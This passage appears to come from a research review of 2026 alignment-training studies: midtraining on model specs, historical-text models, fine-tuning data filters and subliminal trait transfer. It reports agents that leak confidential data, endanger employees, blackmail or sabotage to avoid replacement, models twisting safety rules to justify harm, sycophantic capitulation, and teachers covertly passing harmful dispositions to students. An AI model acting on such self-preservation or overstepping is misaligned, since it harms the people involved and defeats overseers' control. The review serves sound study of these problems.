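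The team also ran a small filtered-corpus experiment on the post-training data. For each of five articles of the constitution, it removed every conversation that cited the article, trained on the rest, and then gave the model prompts that would normally lead it to cite that article. The model pretrained with reflections still cited the article 21% as often as it did after full post-training, while the model pretrained without them never did. Since the only remaining examples were in the pretraining text, this is good evidence that something learned in pretraining carried over to the assistant's replies. But the experiment measures whether the model cites a numbered article, and a model that has never seen the numbering could hardly do that. A test of conduct would compare how often the two models follow the article.

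Post-training still mattered a great deal. Most of the special benefit on the dilemmas disappeared when the team fine-tuned on ordinary answers to the same prompts, without the persona's voice. The values from pretraining affected the assistant's choices only when its later training resembled the reflections. But raising the share of safety examples in post-training from 0% to 60% had little effect on how the assistant handled the dilemmas or followed the constitution.

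Minder and colleagues disagree with Tice and colleagues about timing. In their experiment, reflections added only in midtraining improved resistance to jailbreaks but had little effect on how well the model followed the constitution and none on its answers to the dilemmas. The difference may come from the tests. Tice and colleagues' documents described dilemmas like those in their test questions, so adding a small amount late in training may have been enough, whereas Minder and colleagues' reflections commented on ordinary web pages, so the model had to generalize much further.

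Scale may matter too, though two model sizes are not enough to establish a trend. Early reflections outperformed late ones on the dilemmas by about 4 points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, and by 19 points for the larger model trained on more data.

### Training only on old text

A cutoff date is a much simpler filter than a list of words. Researchers keep what people published before a certain year and leave out the rest, along with all modern discussion of AI, human rights and nuclear war. Two of the largest such models are:

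- **talkie-1930**, which has 13 billion parameters. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained it on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases from before 1930.
- **TypewriterLM**, which has 7.24 billion parameters and which Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Language Model from 1913*. Its corpus contains 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913, nearly 98% of them from books in Harvard's library.

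Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, asked talkie-1930 and GPT-5.5, a modern OpenAI model, for moral judgments. They turned 12 questions from old opinion surveys into unfinished sentences, such as "Striking or spanking a child who misbehaves is". Each model gave a one-word verdict and then a reason. The team sampled each item 25 times per model and usually chose an answer that reflected the majority verdict.

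The two models gave opposite answers on 10 of the 12 items, which covered subjects such as married women's jobs, contraception, the death penalty, premarital sex and interracial marriage. talkie-1930's answer on spanking was "justifiable, because it prevents him from doing worse." Its other answers described the death penalty for murder as justifiable and interracial marriage as unsuccessful.

A count of 10 out of 12 overstates how far apart the models are in general, because the researchers chose contested subjects, some of them from the survey questions on which public opinion had changed most. GPT-5.5 also avoided taking a side in 94 of 300 initial answers, so the researchers restricted it to a positive or negative verdict. On spanking and euthanasia, talkie-1930 gave answers on both sides.

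Yakura and colleagues compared talkie-1930's verdicts with the majority view in the oldest available polls. The verdicts matched the majority on five of the eight items from Gallup surveys. Tossing a coin would produce at least five matches about 36% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the model reflects public opinion of its period. The polls were also taken after the model's cutoff, some of them decades later. Even a perfect model of the surviving text would mostly reflect the views of people who could write and publish.

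The researchers mainly wanted to see how talking to such a model affects people, so they randomly assigned 240 adults to talk to one of the two models. Before the conversations, both groups thought that people valued kindness and honesty more a century ago than today. Afterwards, this belief had essentially disappeared among those who talked to talkie-1930 and had barely changed in the other group. Some participants noticed that talkie-1930 endorsed equality in the abstract but made judgments about particular groups that contradicted it. If that pattern is systematic, a model can learn a general principle without applying it to cases where the people who wrote its training text didn't apply it.

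The comparison with GPT-5.5 can't show what caused the different moral judgments, because the models also differ in size, style and later training. A better comparison would be with another model from the makers of talkie-1930, which has the same design and training budget but was trained on modern web text. Even then, everything about the training text would differ at once, including its vocabulary, its genres and what its authors knew. If the two models judged contraception differently, they might have learned different values or different facts about its effects.

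### Leaks from later years

A date filter works only if the dates are right. Despite its cutoff, talkie-1930 can correctly name the president of the United States in 1936. Luo and colleagues found that their model had information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both to library catalogues, which may list a journal under the year it began, so a volume from the 1960s can pass the filter if the first volume appeared before 1913.

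To measure such leaks, the team asked the models about 1,744 historical events. Versions of TypewriterLM showed knowledge of 0.3% to 0.6% of the events after its cutoff, compared with 0.9% for the chat version of talkie-1930. A model could still contain much more leaked information than it can recall, since even the best version of TypewriterLM showed knowledge of only about 20% of the events before 1913.

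Leaked values would be harder to detect than leaked facts. Researchers can test for a leaked fact by asking the model for the date of an event, but a tolerant answer about divorce could come from a progressive author of 1905 or from a misdated volume of 1965. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may miss such leaks. To find them, researchers would have to elicit particular answers and judge them.

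Chat training can introduce modern values even if the pretraining text is free of them, because the usual methods rely on answers written by modern people or models, or on a modern model's ratings. The developers of talkie-1930 used a modern model's feedback to make it a conversational assistant. Yakura and colleagues don't make clear whether their results come from this version. They describe the model as having no instruction tuning in one place, but elsewhere call the system that participants used instruction-tuned. If the results do come from this version, that feedback could have softened some of talkie-1930's judgments and left others unchanged.

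Luo and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by building every answer from a passage published before 1913. An answer could use only words from its passage, apart from a short list of function words like "the" and "this". A program discarded answers that broke this rule. Claude Opus wrote matching questions for the first 1,000 answers. The team then trained the historical model to write questions and used it to produce about 288,000 more examples.

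This prevents modern vocabulary from entering the answers, but modern judgment can still influence which answers the model trains on. A present-day language model ranked the first answers for quality and later decided which question-answer pairs were coherent enough to keep. If it favored answers that seem reasonable today, the selection could shift the trained model's values.

Researchers could make date filters more precise by starting from one historical model and varying only the text it is trained on next. Yakura and colleagues propose continuing a 1930 model's training up to 1950 in two versions, one with material about the Second World War and one without. They note that deleting that material would not produce the second corpus, because nearly all text from those years refers to the war. Someone would have to write a substitute, and there would be no historical record to check the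 resulting model's answers against.

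## Identical demonstrations with different explanations, 2026

Documents that explain why an assistant should behave a certain way are much easier to write than a substitute for decades of historical text. In 2026, several teams gave models the same demonstrations of good conduct with different explanations, or with none, and tested which values the models showed in new situations.

### Two reasons to prefer cream cheese

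A model spec is a document in which a developer sets out how its models should behave. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, midtrained models on synthetic documents that discuss such a spec, then fine-tuned them on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour. (This is a different team from the Li and colleagues who studied emergent misalignment.)

Their first experiment used Llama 3.1 8B and a set of chats in which the assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. Like the coin at the end of every CoinRun level, these chats are ambiguous, since someone might prefer cream cheese because it is cheap and easy to find, because it is American, or just for its taste. The team wrote one spec that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by pro-American values. They midtrained one copy of the model on documents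 about the first spec and another on documents about the second, then fine-tuned both copies on the same chats.

The test covered subjects unrelated to cheese. The model trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the other model took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Since the fine-tuning was identical, the difference must come from the learned prior.

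But it could have come from the documents alone. A model that trains on thousands of pages about an assistant with pro-American values may give pro-American answers whether or not it ever trains on the cheese chats. Li and colleagues found that models trained on the documents without the chats showed the values less strongly. A stricter test is whether the documents have a larger effect on models that also train on the chats. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models and calculated

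interaction = [T(documents, chats) − T(no documents, chats)] − [T(documents, no chats) − T(no documents, no chats)],

where T is how often a model shows the trait. To take invented numbers, suppose the documents raise pro-American answers from 40% to 60% in models that skip the chats, and from 45% to 75% in models that train on them. The interaction is then 30 − 20 = 10 points. These are the actual results, in points:

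| Model | Affordability | Pro-American values |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −4.0 | 16.0 |
| Gemma | 11.5 | 4.3 |
| OLMo | −0.8 | 9.2 |
| Qwen | −2.5 | 2.0 |
| Mistral Nemo | 19.9 | 1.0 |
| Granite | 8.4 | 6.2 |

Six of the 12 results are clearly above zero, Gemma's 4.3 is marginal, and the other five could be zero. A positive result can also be misleading. After the pro-American documents, OLMo gave fewer pro-American answers with the cheese chats than without them. Its interaction is positive only because the chats reduced those answers even more in the model that had no documents.

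The documents therefore sometimes change what a model learns from ambiguous chats, but the effect is small and varies between models. Baines and colleagues trained each model once per condition, whereas the original experiment used four random seeds, and they had to reconstruct some of the original data. Chance and differences in method may explain part of the variation.

### Agents that are about to be replaced

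Li and colleagues then tried the method on more serious conduct. In these tests, a model works as a company's email agent and discovers from the messages that it may be replaced. It can try to prevent this by leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. The demonstrations contained no situations like this, only short conversations in which the assistant gave one reply and used no tools.

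The spec explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust arguments that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. These are the rates of misconduct for two Qwen models:

| Training | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | Qwen3, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None of the new training | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
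| Documents, then the same conversations | 5% | 7% |

Most of the improvement depended on the documents for Qwen2.5 and on the conversations for Qwen3. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) retested the published Qwen3 models on two kinds of scenario. Midtraining lowered the average misconduct rate from 12.3% to 4.3%, entirely because data theft fell from 20% to zero. In scenarios where the agent could let someone die, the misconduct rate rose from 4.7% to 8.7%.

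The training also made Qwen3 less capable. After training only on the conversations, it answered 46% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, down from about 70%, and similar training often left models unable to finish an answer. A model in that state might also fail to carry out a harmful plan. However, when de la Fuente and Conmy mixed the conversations with Qwen3's own answers to ordinary requests, accuracy returned to 69% and misconduct was only 4%, so the good conduct didn't depend on the lost ability.

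Li and colleagues also varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000, with the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer conversations to reach the same result if it had trained on the documents first. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer when the conversations had no written reasoning and 10 times fewer when they did. These figures don't count the training on the documents themselves. With enough conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3 came close to zero misconduct with or without the documents, so the researchers could no longer tell whether the documents helped.

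### Rules, subrules and reasons

Developers disagree about whether a spec should mainly list rules or explain the values behind them. One argument for explanations is that knowing what a rule is for helps in cases the rule doesn't mention, as with the nursery gate. The argument for rules is that a longer list covers more cases and leaves less room for interpretation.

To compare the two, Li and colleagues wrote three specs around the same five rules. The first stated only the rules, the second added the reasons for each rule, and the third divided the rules into enough subrules to match the second in length. The amount of training data was the same for all three.

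Both additions reduced misconduct. The clearest difference between them was in what the team calls policy misuse, where a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful act:

| Spec | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules and subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules and reasons | 2% | 0% |

The two longer specs were equally long, so length doesn't explain why reasons helped more than subrules. But an explanation of why a rule exists may also mention the excuses people make for breaking it. If so, the documents would contain nearly direct evidence about policy misuse, and the model wouldn't have to infer much from the rule's purpose.

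### When a few demonstrations favour another motive

Real fine-tuning data contains mistakes, so developers need to know whether an explanation still has an effect when some demonstrations contradict it. Baines and colleagues studied this with an invented shipping business in which the model assigns trading crews to voyages. One set of documents described clerks who follow a charter that gives priority to the qualified crews with the fewest voyages that year. The other set described clerks who always choose the cheapest crew.

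The two sets were closely matched. A language model that had no information about either rule planned the titles, audiences and summaries, and another model then wrote each planned document twice, once for each rule. After midtraining, the models trained on 8,192 demonstrations. In the ambiguous version, the charter and the lowest price always pointed to the same crew. In another version, 164 of the demonstrations, or 2%, favoured the motive that the documents had not described. The team then tested the models on cases where the motives conflict. These are the results for GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion parameters:

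| Documents | Demonstrations | Choices that fit the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | All ambiguous | 90% |
| Charter | 2% favour the cheapest crew | 13% |
| Lowest price | All ambiguous | 92% |
| Lowest price | 2% favour the charter | 46% |

So 164 examples outweighed midtraining on 190 million tokens. This is not very surprising, because the examples favour the cheapest crew and so make the data unambiguous. "Choose the cheapest" fits all of the demonstrations, while "follow the charter" fits only 98%. Warstadt and colleagues' pretrained models also switched rules after a small share of disambiguating examples. Still, a developer would want the model to keep following the charter when 2% of the demonstrations are wrong. When Baines and colleagues let 10% of the demonstrations favour each motive, so that neither rule fitted all of them, both motives still weakened.

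Asking the models about their values didn't reveal the change. The model that followed the charter in 90% of cases described and endorsed it about as often as the model that followed it in 13%.

The documents worked better in the agent tests. When none of the conversations violated the spec, the team's own version of the midtrained Qwen2.5 misbehaved 6% of the time. When 2% did, the rate rose to 31%, compared with 65% for a model that had not been trained on the documents. At 20%, the midtrained model's rate reached 67%, the same as the original model's. Qwen3 was less sensitive and reached its original rate only when 80% of the conversations violated the spec.

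Baines and colleagues also taught a Gemma 4 model the ambiguous shipping task by reinforcement learning instead of by demonstrations. With this method, the charter documents raised the share of charter-following choices by only 8 points, compared with 34 points with demonstrations. When the team let the model reason before answering, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the cheapest crew.

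### Rules that the demonstrations leave out

Developers can't demonstrate every rule in a long spec, so they hope that a model trained on documents about the whole spec and on demonstrations of some of it will follow the rest. Baines and colleagues tested this with demonstrations in which only five of the charter's seven clauses ever affected the choice. The demonstrations always followed the charter, even when doing so was more expensive.

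All the models learned the five clauses, with or without the charter documents. The documents helped with the other two clauses, but neither GLM nor a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model followed those two reliably. GLM followed the charter on them in 53% of cases after training on the charter documents and 19% after training on unrelated ones. The figures for Gemma were 37% and 26%.

The team then filtered the documents, many of which included worked cases showing how a clerk applied a clause to particular crews. They removed the worked cases for the two missing clauses and added the same amount of text describing those clauses in general terms. The benefit of midtraining shrank in both models but did not disappear. A good part of what had looked like generalization from an explanation was therefore learning from the examples in the documents.

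The result was worse in a second invented world, where the documents described "Python 4", a fictional programming language with rules such as ending every line with two semicolons. The demonstrations used four of its unusual features and left out four others. The models used the omitted features less as fine-tuning went on. Seeing hundreds of solutions that never use a feature may teach a model to avoid it, just as people in the farm experiments took a list of permissions to mean that everything else was forbidden.

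### Demonstrations that include ethical reasoning

Developers can also put the explanation in the demonstrations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its models from blackmailing people, sabotaging a competitor's research or framing people for crimes in fictional tests. The researchers started with about 10,000 transcripts of similar temptations and kept only those in which the assistant resisted. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on them lowered the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%.

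The team then added an instruction to the prompt and generated new responses to such situations. The best instruction told the model to consider its role carefully, admit uncertainty, act openly and leave final decisions to humans. The team deleted the instruction before training. The assistant resisted temptation in both datasets, but in the new responses it discussed its obligations at more length. In one response, it reasoned that changing performance data would be falsifying records, and decided to object through proper channels. Training on the new responses reduced misconduct to about 3%.

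In the third dataset, the user has the dilemma and the assistant gives advice. For example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to act more widely without human approval. The assistant declines to name a threshold, because that decision belongs to the people who run and regulate the grid, and suggests what they should investigate first. No example shows an AI tempted to act for its own benefit, so the dataset is indirect evidence about the test.

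| Training data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Temptations like the test, ordinary good responses | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar temptations, responses generated with the instruction | about 30 million | 3% |
| More data of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that resembled the test. It also improved conduct more on a broader assessment. Training on near-copies of a test can improve the test result without improving much else. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such copies, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests but misbehaved in very different situations more often than later models did.

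Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why an action is right works better than only showing it the action. Their data fits this conclusion, but the comparisons changed more than the reasons. The instruction asked for openness and deference to humans, which are close to the conduct being tested, and it may have changed what the assistant did as well as how it explained itself. In the last step of making the advice dataset, Claude rewrote every response to fit Anthropic's constitution better. Without this step, misconduct was 19%, even though an instruction based on the constitution had already shaped the first drafts. The rewriting clearly mattered, but it also could have improved the recommendations, the reasoning or both.

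Some of the gains had little to do with reasons. When the team added descriptions of tools to its reinforcement-learning conversations, misconduct in the agent tests fell faster, although the assistant never needed the tools. This fits the finding that fine-tuning affects behavior most on prompts that resemble the training prompts.

### A stated policy and an irrelevant sentence

To study the effect of stated reasons with less compute, de la Fuente and Conmy taught a small Qwen model to put its final answers in a box. All 150 training examples were simple maths problems with boxed answers. The test prompts were requests for things like gift ideas, facts and technical help. In one version of the training data, every response began with a sentence saying that the assistant always boxes its final answer. In other versions, the opening sentence had nothing to do with boxes.

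| First sentence of each training response | Non-maths answers in a box |
|---|---|
| No added sentence | 10.3% |
| The assistant always boxes its final answer | 94.5% |
| "This is one question from a larger set of problems." | 62.5% |
| "I always put my full effort into every question" | 44.5% |
| Other irrelevant sentences | 21.5% to 24.7% |

The statement about boxes gives a policy without explaining what the boxes are for. It probably works because the model learns to begin its replies with the statement and then continues consistently with what it has written. In support of this, the model learned to write the statement and boxed 97.4% of non-maths answers even when the researchers excluded the boxed answers from the training loss.

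The irrelevant sentences are harder to explain. The best one produced 62% of the policy sentence's improvement:

(62.5 − 10.3) / (94.5 − 10.3) = 0.62.

De la Fuente and Conmy suggest that it may have led the model to treat every question as a problem with a formatted answer, but they have no firm explanation. In any case, added text can make a behaviour spread even if it contains no reason for that behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues report no comparable test using added text irrelevant to ethics, so some of the improvement they found could have a similar cause.

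Another experiment comes closer to such a control. The researchers trained models on several versions of advice about animals. One version recommended moving a harmless spider outdoors because it might be able to suffer. Another recommended the same thing because spiders eat pests and killing them makes a mess. Models trained on the moral version showed more concern for animals in new situations. However, the judge scored how much concern each answer expressed. A model can express more concern just by repeating the kind of reason it was trained on, so the result doesn't show that the model's recommendations changed.

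### What later training erases

Assistants usually go through more training after they learn a value. De la Fuente and Conmy continued training the two published Qwen3 models on ordinary requests. At the worst point, the model trained only on conversations had lost 88% of its improvement in the agent tests, and the model first trained on documents had lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single run, and De la Fuente and Conmy didn't test whether the boxing habit would survive further training.

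Ordinary examples did little harm to the new behaviour when the researchers mixed them in from the start, but the behaviour faded when the examples came afterwards.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found that an advantage from documents could disappear completely. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents claiming that helpful, honest and harmless AI systems naturally develop empathy for animals. Another copy trained on questions with compassionate answers. Both then trained on unrelated instructions. The table shows their scores on a test of moral reasoning about animals:

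| Unrelated examples | Documents | Questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

Most of the documents' effect was gone after 2,500 examples. After that, the gap closed because the second model improved faster, although nothing in its new training concerned animals. The score seems to depend partly on general skill at answering questions, so it is an imperfect measure of how much compassion remained. The first model's initial advantage is also hard to interpret, because it had trained on 5.12 million relevant tokens and the second model on 0.19 million.

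Another of the study's results lasted longer. Training on documents about animals also made a model more compassionate toward people than training on documents about urban density did, although the animal documents never mentioned people. This difference was still significant after unrelated training, but the test had only 15 questions, some of them about other subjects.

Evidence from commercial developers is mixed. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of training on documents about Claude's constitution lasted through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports on a model the size of o4-mini trained on Tice and colleagues' stories about aligned or misaligned AI. After reasoning training, the stories still had a small effect on answers to Tice and colleagues' questions, but no consistent effect in realistic agent tests. The later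 training may explain the difference. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, so it reinforced what the documents described, while OpenAI's covered mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks and included no safety training.

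## Filtering unwanted behaviour out of fine-tuning data, 2026

In 2026, several teams tried to remove unwanted traits that assistants had acquired in fine-tuning by deleting the examples that showed those traits and training again, but this often failed. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) gives a reason to try this approach. The company's interpretability team gave pretrained Gemini 3 models only supervised fine-tuning, and these models scored similarly to the released versions on tests of misaligned decisions, cheating and unsafe answers. If most of Gemini's safety-relevant behaviour is in place after supervised fine-tuning, editing that data should be a good way to change it.

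### Seven habits of an Olmo model

Rosser and Lee, supervised by Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, started from a version of Olmo 3 7B that had been through midtraining but not fine-tuning. They fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples, 1% of the data used for the published assistant, using LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small set of added parameters. They then picked seven behaviours that had become more common: bold type, both-sides framing, references to ethical frameworks, liberal-leaning answers, answers favourable to the Chinese government, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests.

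For each behaviour, they ranked all the examples by how much each seemed to contribute to it, using four kinds of method. The first had a language model read and score every example. The second used a probe, a simple classifier, to look for the behaviour in the model's activations. The third compared how fine-tuning had shifted the activations on an example and on the test questions, and the fourth used influence functions. They then removed the top 10% or 25% of examples, retrained the model, and compared it with one retrained after removing the same number of random examples.

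For six of the seven behaviours, targeted removal was generally no better than random removal. Filtering with one probe seemed to reduce references to ethical frameworks, but the resulting model had barely become an assistant and scored like the starting model on everything else. Most surprisingly, removing 2,500 examples did not make the phrase "your feelings are valid" less common, even though only about 50 examples in the full dataset (0.2%) combined "valid" with a word like "feelings" or "concern".

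The ranking methods do work in an easier case. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. They then removed the 6,000 examples that each method ranked highest:

| Method | Bad examples left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 6,000 | 18.7% |
| Random | 2,981 | 13.9% |
| Influence functions | 1,751 | 12.2% |
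| Activation shift | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 163 | 0.0% |

So a filter can miss some bad examples and still succeed, at least when plenty of good ones remain. Without good examples, a few hundred bad ones can be enough to misalign a model. Paulo and colleagues got about as much misalignment from training on a random 5% of their bad career advice, some 300 examples, as from training on all of it.

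Of the seven behaviours, filtering clearly reduced only refusal. Refusals did not increase when Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the starting model on coding problems alone. Adding the examples that the judge or the probe had ranked in the top 25% for refusal brought refusals back. The model therefore seems to have learned to refuse from a specific, identifiable part of the data.

Most of the other behaviours appeared even after training on coding problems alone. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned them in midtraining, which included instruction-following data and reasoning traces, and that almost any fine-tuning makes it act as an assistant and brings them out. As evidence, when they started the untuned model's reasoning with the word "Okay", its behaviour moved toward the fine-tuned model's on most tests and fully matched it for some behaviours. When they fine-tuned a model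 without midtraining instead, filtering worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings.

These results are uncertain for two reasons. The fine-tuned model gave a usable answer only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published assistant, so the tests partly measured whether it could hold a conversation. The filters may also have missed direct evidence. Rosser and Lee do not report how many of the 50 or so examples about valid feelings each method caught. They instructed their judge to ignore an example's topic and look for indirect signs such as deference and hedging, so it may have missed the plainest cases.

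### Filters that worked

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) describes a success on real preference data. Before preference training, Olmo 2 7B refused requests like "Write a message spreading false information about a competitor (no more than 50 words)". Afterwards it often complied, but only when the request included an instruction about format or style, such as the word limit in this example.

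To find the cause, the researchers averaged the model's activations over each response, which gives a vector a, and scored every training pair by

score = cos( v, a(preferred reply) − a(rejected reply) ),

where v is the average of a(reply after preference training) − a(reply before it) on harmful requests of this kind. A high score means that the pair pushes the model in the direction in which its behaviour changed. The team then retrained the model on edited data:

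| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful compliance |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs of 378,000 | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected replies in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove all replies by four of the 20 models that wrote the data | 84% |

Removing the pairs did not make the model worse at mathematics or following instructions. Scoring the data with the probe cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for a language model judge. Filtering by the probe's ranking also reduced the unwanted behaviour the most.

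Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, had similar success with datasets that were half harmful and half ordinary. They also filtered a collection of human-written conversations. Training on the whole collection raised a model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of conversations ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. The lower evil score may be partly due to training on less data, since the score generally rose with the amount of data.

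In most of these successes, the bad behaviour was visible in the examples. In Goodfire's highest-scoring pairs, the preferred reply contained crude or explicit material and the rejected reply declined to write it. These pairs showed the behaviour directly, or nearly so, and were confined to a limited part of the data. But the most effective edit removed every reply from certain source models, which suggests that it also matters which model wrote a reply.

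### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

The same probe method failed on a different trait. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model gives a correct answer and then abandons it when the user objects. For Olmo 3 7B, the rate rose from 12% to 32% during preference training. Removing the 60,000 pairs that the probe ranked highest did not lower the rate.

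The data had little for a filter to find. Only 4% of the pairs contained a multi-turn conversation, and a user corrected a fact in only 11 pairs. The assistant did not give up a correct answer in any of those 11. Preferred replies also agreed with users no more often than rejected ones did.

Blank and colleagues traced the sycophancy to the models that had written the replies. For about half of the data, Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred reply and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The larger model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training on this half alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, compared with 0.6% when the labels were reversed.

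The mathematics of preference training suggests how this could happen. The usual method implicitly gives a reply y the reward

r(y) = β × log( π_new(y) / π_old(y) ),

where π_new and π_old are the probabilities of the reply under the model being trained and under the model before this stage, and β is a constant. If one model C wrote all the preferred replies and another model R all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is log( p_C(y) / p_R(y) ). That formula favours anything C is more likely to write than R, including conduct that never comes up in the training prompts.

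Across 15 pairs of source models, the log ratio of their sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. Larger models also tended to be more sycophantic, so the correlation may partly reflect other differences between large and small models.

### Subliminal learning

Developers often train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from text that has nothing to do with it, and called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

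1. Instruct a teacher model to love cats, and have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. Discard every continuation that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the original model, without the instruction, on about 10,000 of the remaining examples.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal. It names cats much more often than before.

A teacher model instructed to love cats can pass that preference to a student trained on numbers the teacher writes. Filtering out mentions of cats can't prevent this, because the data contain only numbers. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) attribute the effect to the instruction shifting the teacher's activations in a particular direction. This shift makes the teacher more likely to write about cats and also slightly changes which digits it writes.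 A student that learns to predict those digits acquires a similar shift, which gives it the preference for cats too. When the researchers removed this direction from the teacher's activations as it wrote, nearly all of the effect disappeared. When they added the direction without giving any instruction, students still learned the trait. The same digits don't produce the same shift in a different model, because its activations are organized differently.

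The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues trained student models on numbers generated by a teacher model that preferred wolves. In the best case, with a system prompt identifying the student as ChatGPT in both training and testing, it named wolves 97.9% of the time, up from 8.9% before training. Without that prompt in the test, the rate fell to 13.0%. The preference weakened with too few or too many trainable parameters, and it disappeared when they trained the whole model.

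Larger datasets can strengthen the transfer of a teacher model's traits to its student. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared each student with one trained on the same kind of data from a teacher without the trait. With 1,000 examples, the teacher's favourite animal stood out from all the alternatives in the student's preferences for 2 of 16 animals, and a tiger-loving teacher might produce a student that preferred lions. With 40,000 examples, it stood out for 14. When the teacher had an evil system prompt, the students' rate of unsafe answers rose from 10.7% with 10,000 examples to 33.7% with 40,000, compared with 2.0% for the control. A developer who tests a dataset by training on a small sample could therefore miss a trait that appears when a model is trained on all of it.

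### Correct answers that carry a disposition

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, tested training data closer to what developers use than number lists. They trained two copies of Qwen3-32B on 22 scenarios, one to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal and the other to avoid it. Both copies then acted as teachers, generating training data by answering science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept only correct answers to questions that every version of the teacher could answer correctly, so the two sets of training data covered the same questions.

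Students from other model families learned the teachers' dispositions along with the science. In tests where a model must choose between its task and human safety, a Granite student avoided harm 51.5% of the time after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher and 28.1% after learning from the other. For a Qwen2.5 student, the rates were 58.7% and 31.0%. Students of Mistral teachers showed weaker and less consistent effects, and no student's refusals of harmful requests consistently followed its teacher's.

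Tang and Yen then looked for the places in the text that carried the difference. At about 2% of positions, the two teachers would have chosen different next tokens. Many of these were ordinary words such as "how", "rather" and "hold". Leaving those positions out of the training loss narrowed the gap between the two students, while leaving out an equal number of random positions did not:

| Positions left out | Gap, Qwen2.5 student | Gap, Granite student |
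|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 points | 23.5 points |
| Random | 27.1 points | 26.1 points |
| Where the teachers would differ | 19.6 points | 9.5 points |

A gap remained in both students, and it also persisted when another model rewrote the answers. Students moved toward their teacher's disposition even when they wrote their own answers and the teacher only scored the tokens. Askin and colleagues found the same for misalignment. They report that the teacher determines where it appears and the data control how much of it the student inherits.

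A student model may pick up its teacher's values from text unrelated to those values, which is a serious problem for experiments that filter model-written data. Suppose researchers delete every conversation about honesty from a dataset written by an honest model, and a student trained on the rest is honest anyway. The student may have generalized from examples of fairness or care, but it may also have picked up honesty from the teacher's answers about chemistry.

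### Changing the teacher of a Gemini model

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested for such transfer in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (June 2026). The team studied three traits of Gemini 3 Flash: expressing distress when repeatedly told it is wrong, doubting that the year is 2026, and blackmailing someone in a fictional test. The fine-tuned Olmo model showed none of these to the same degree, though the likely reason it didn't blackmail anyone is that it rarely noticed the opportunity.

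The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo's fine-tuning data, varying which model wrote the answers. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them, the fine-tuned model doubted the date and blackmailed. It did neither when trained on Olmo's original answers, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, and answers by the Chinese models Kimi and GLM gave similar results. The prompts were the same each time, so the answers must have made the difference. Distress, by contrast, fell when the researchers switched to Olmo's prompts, and it mattered little which model wrote the answers.

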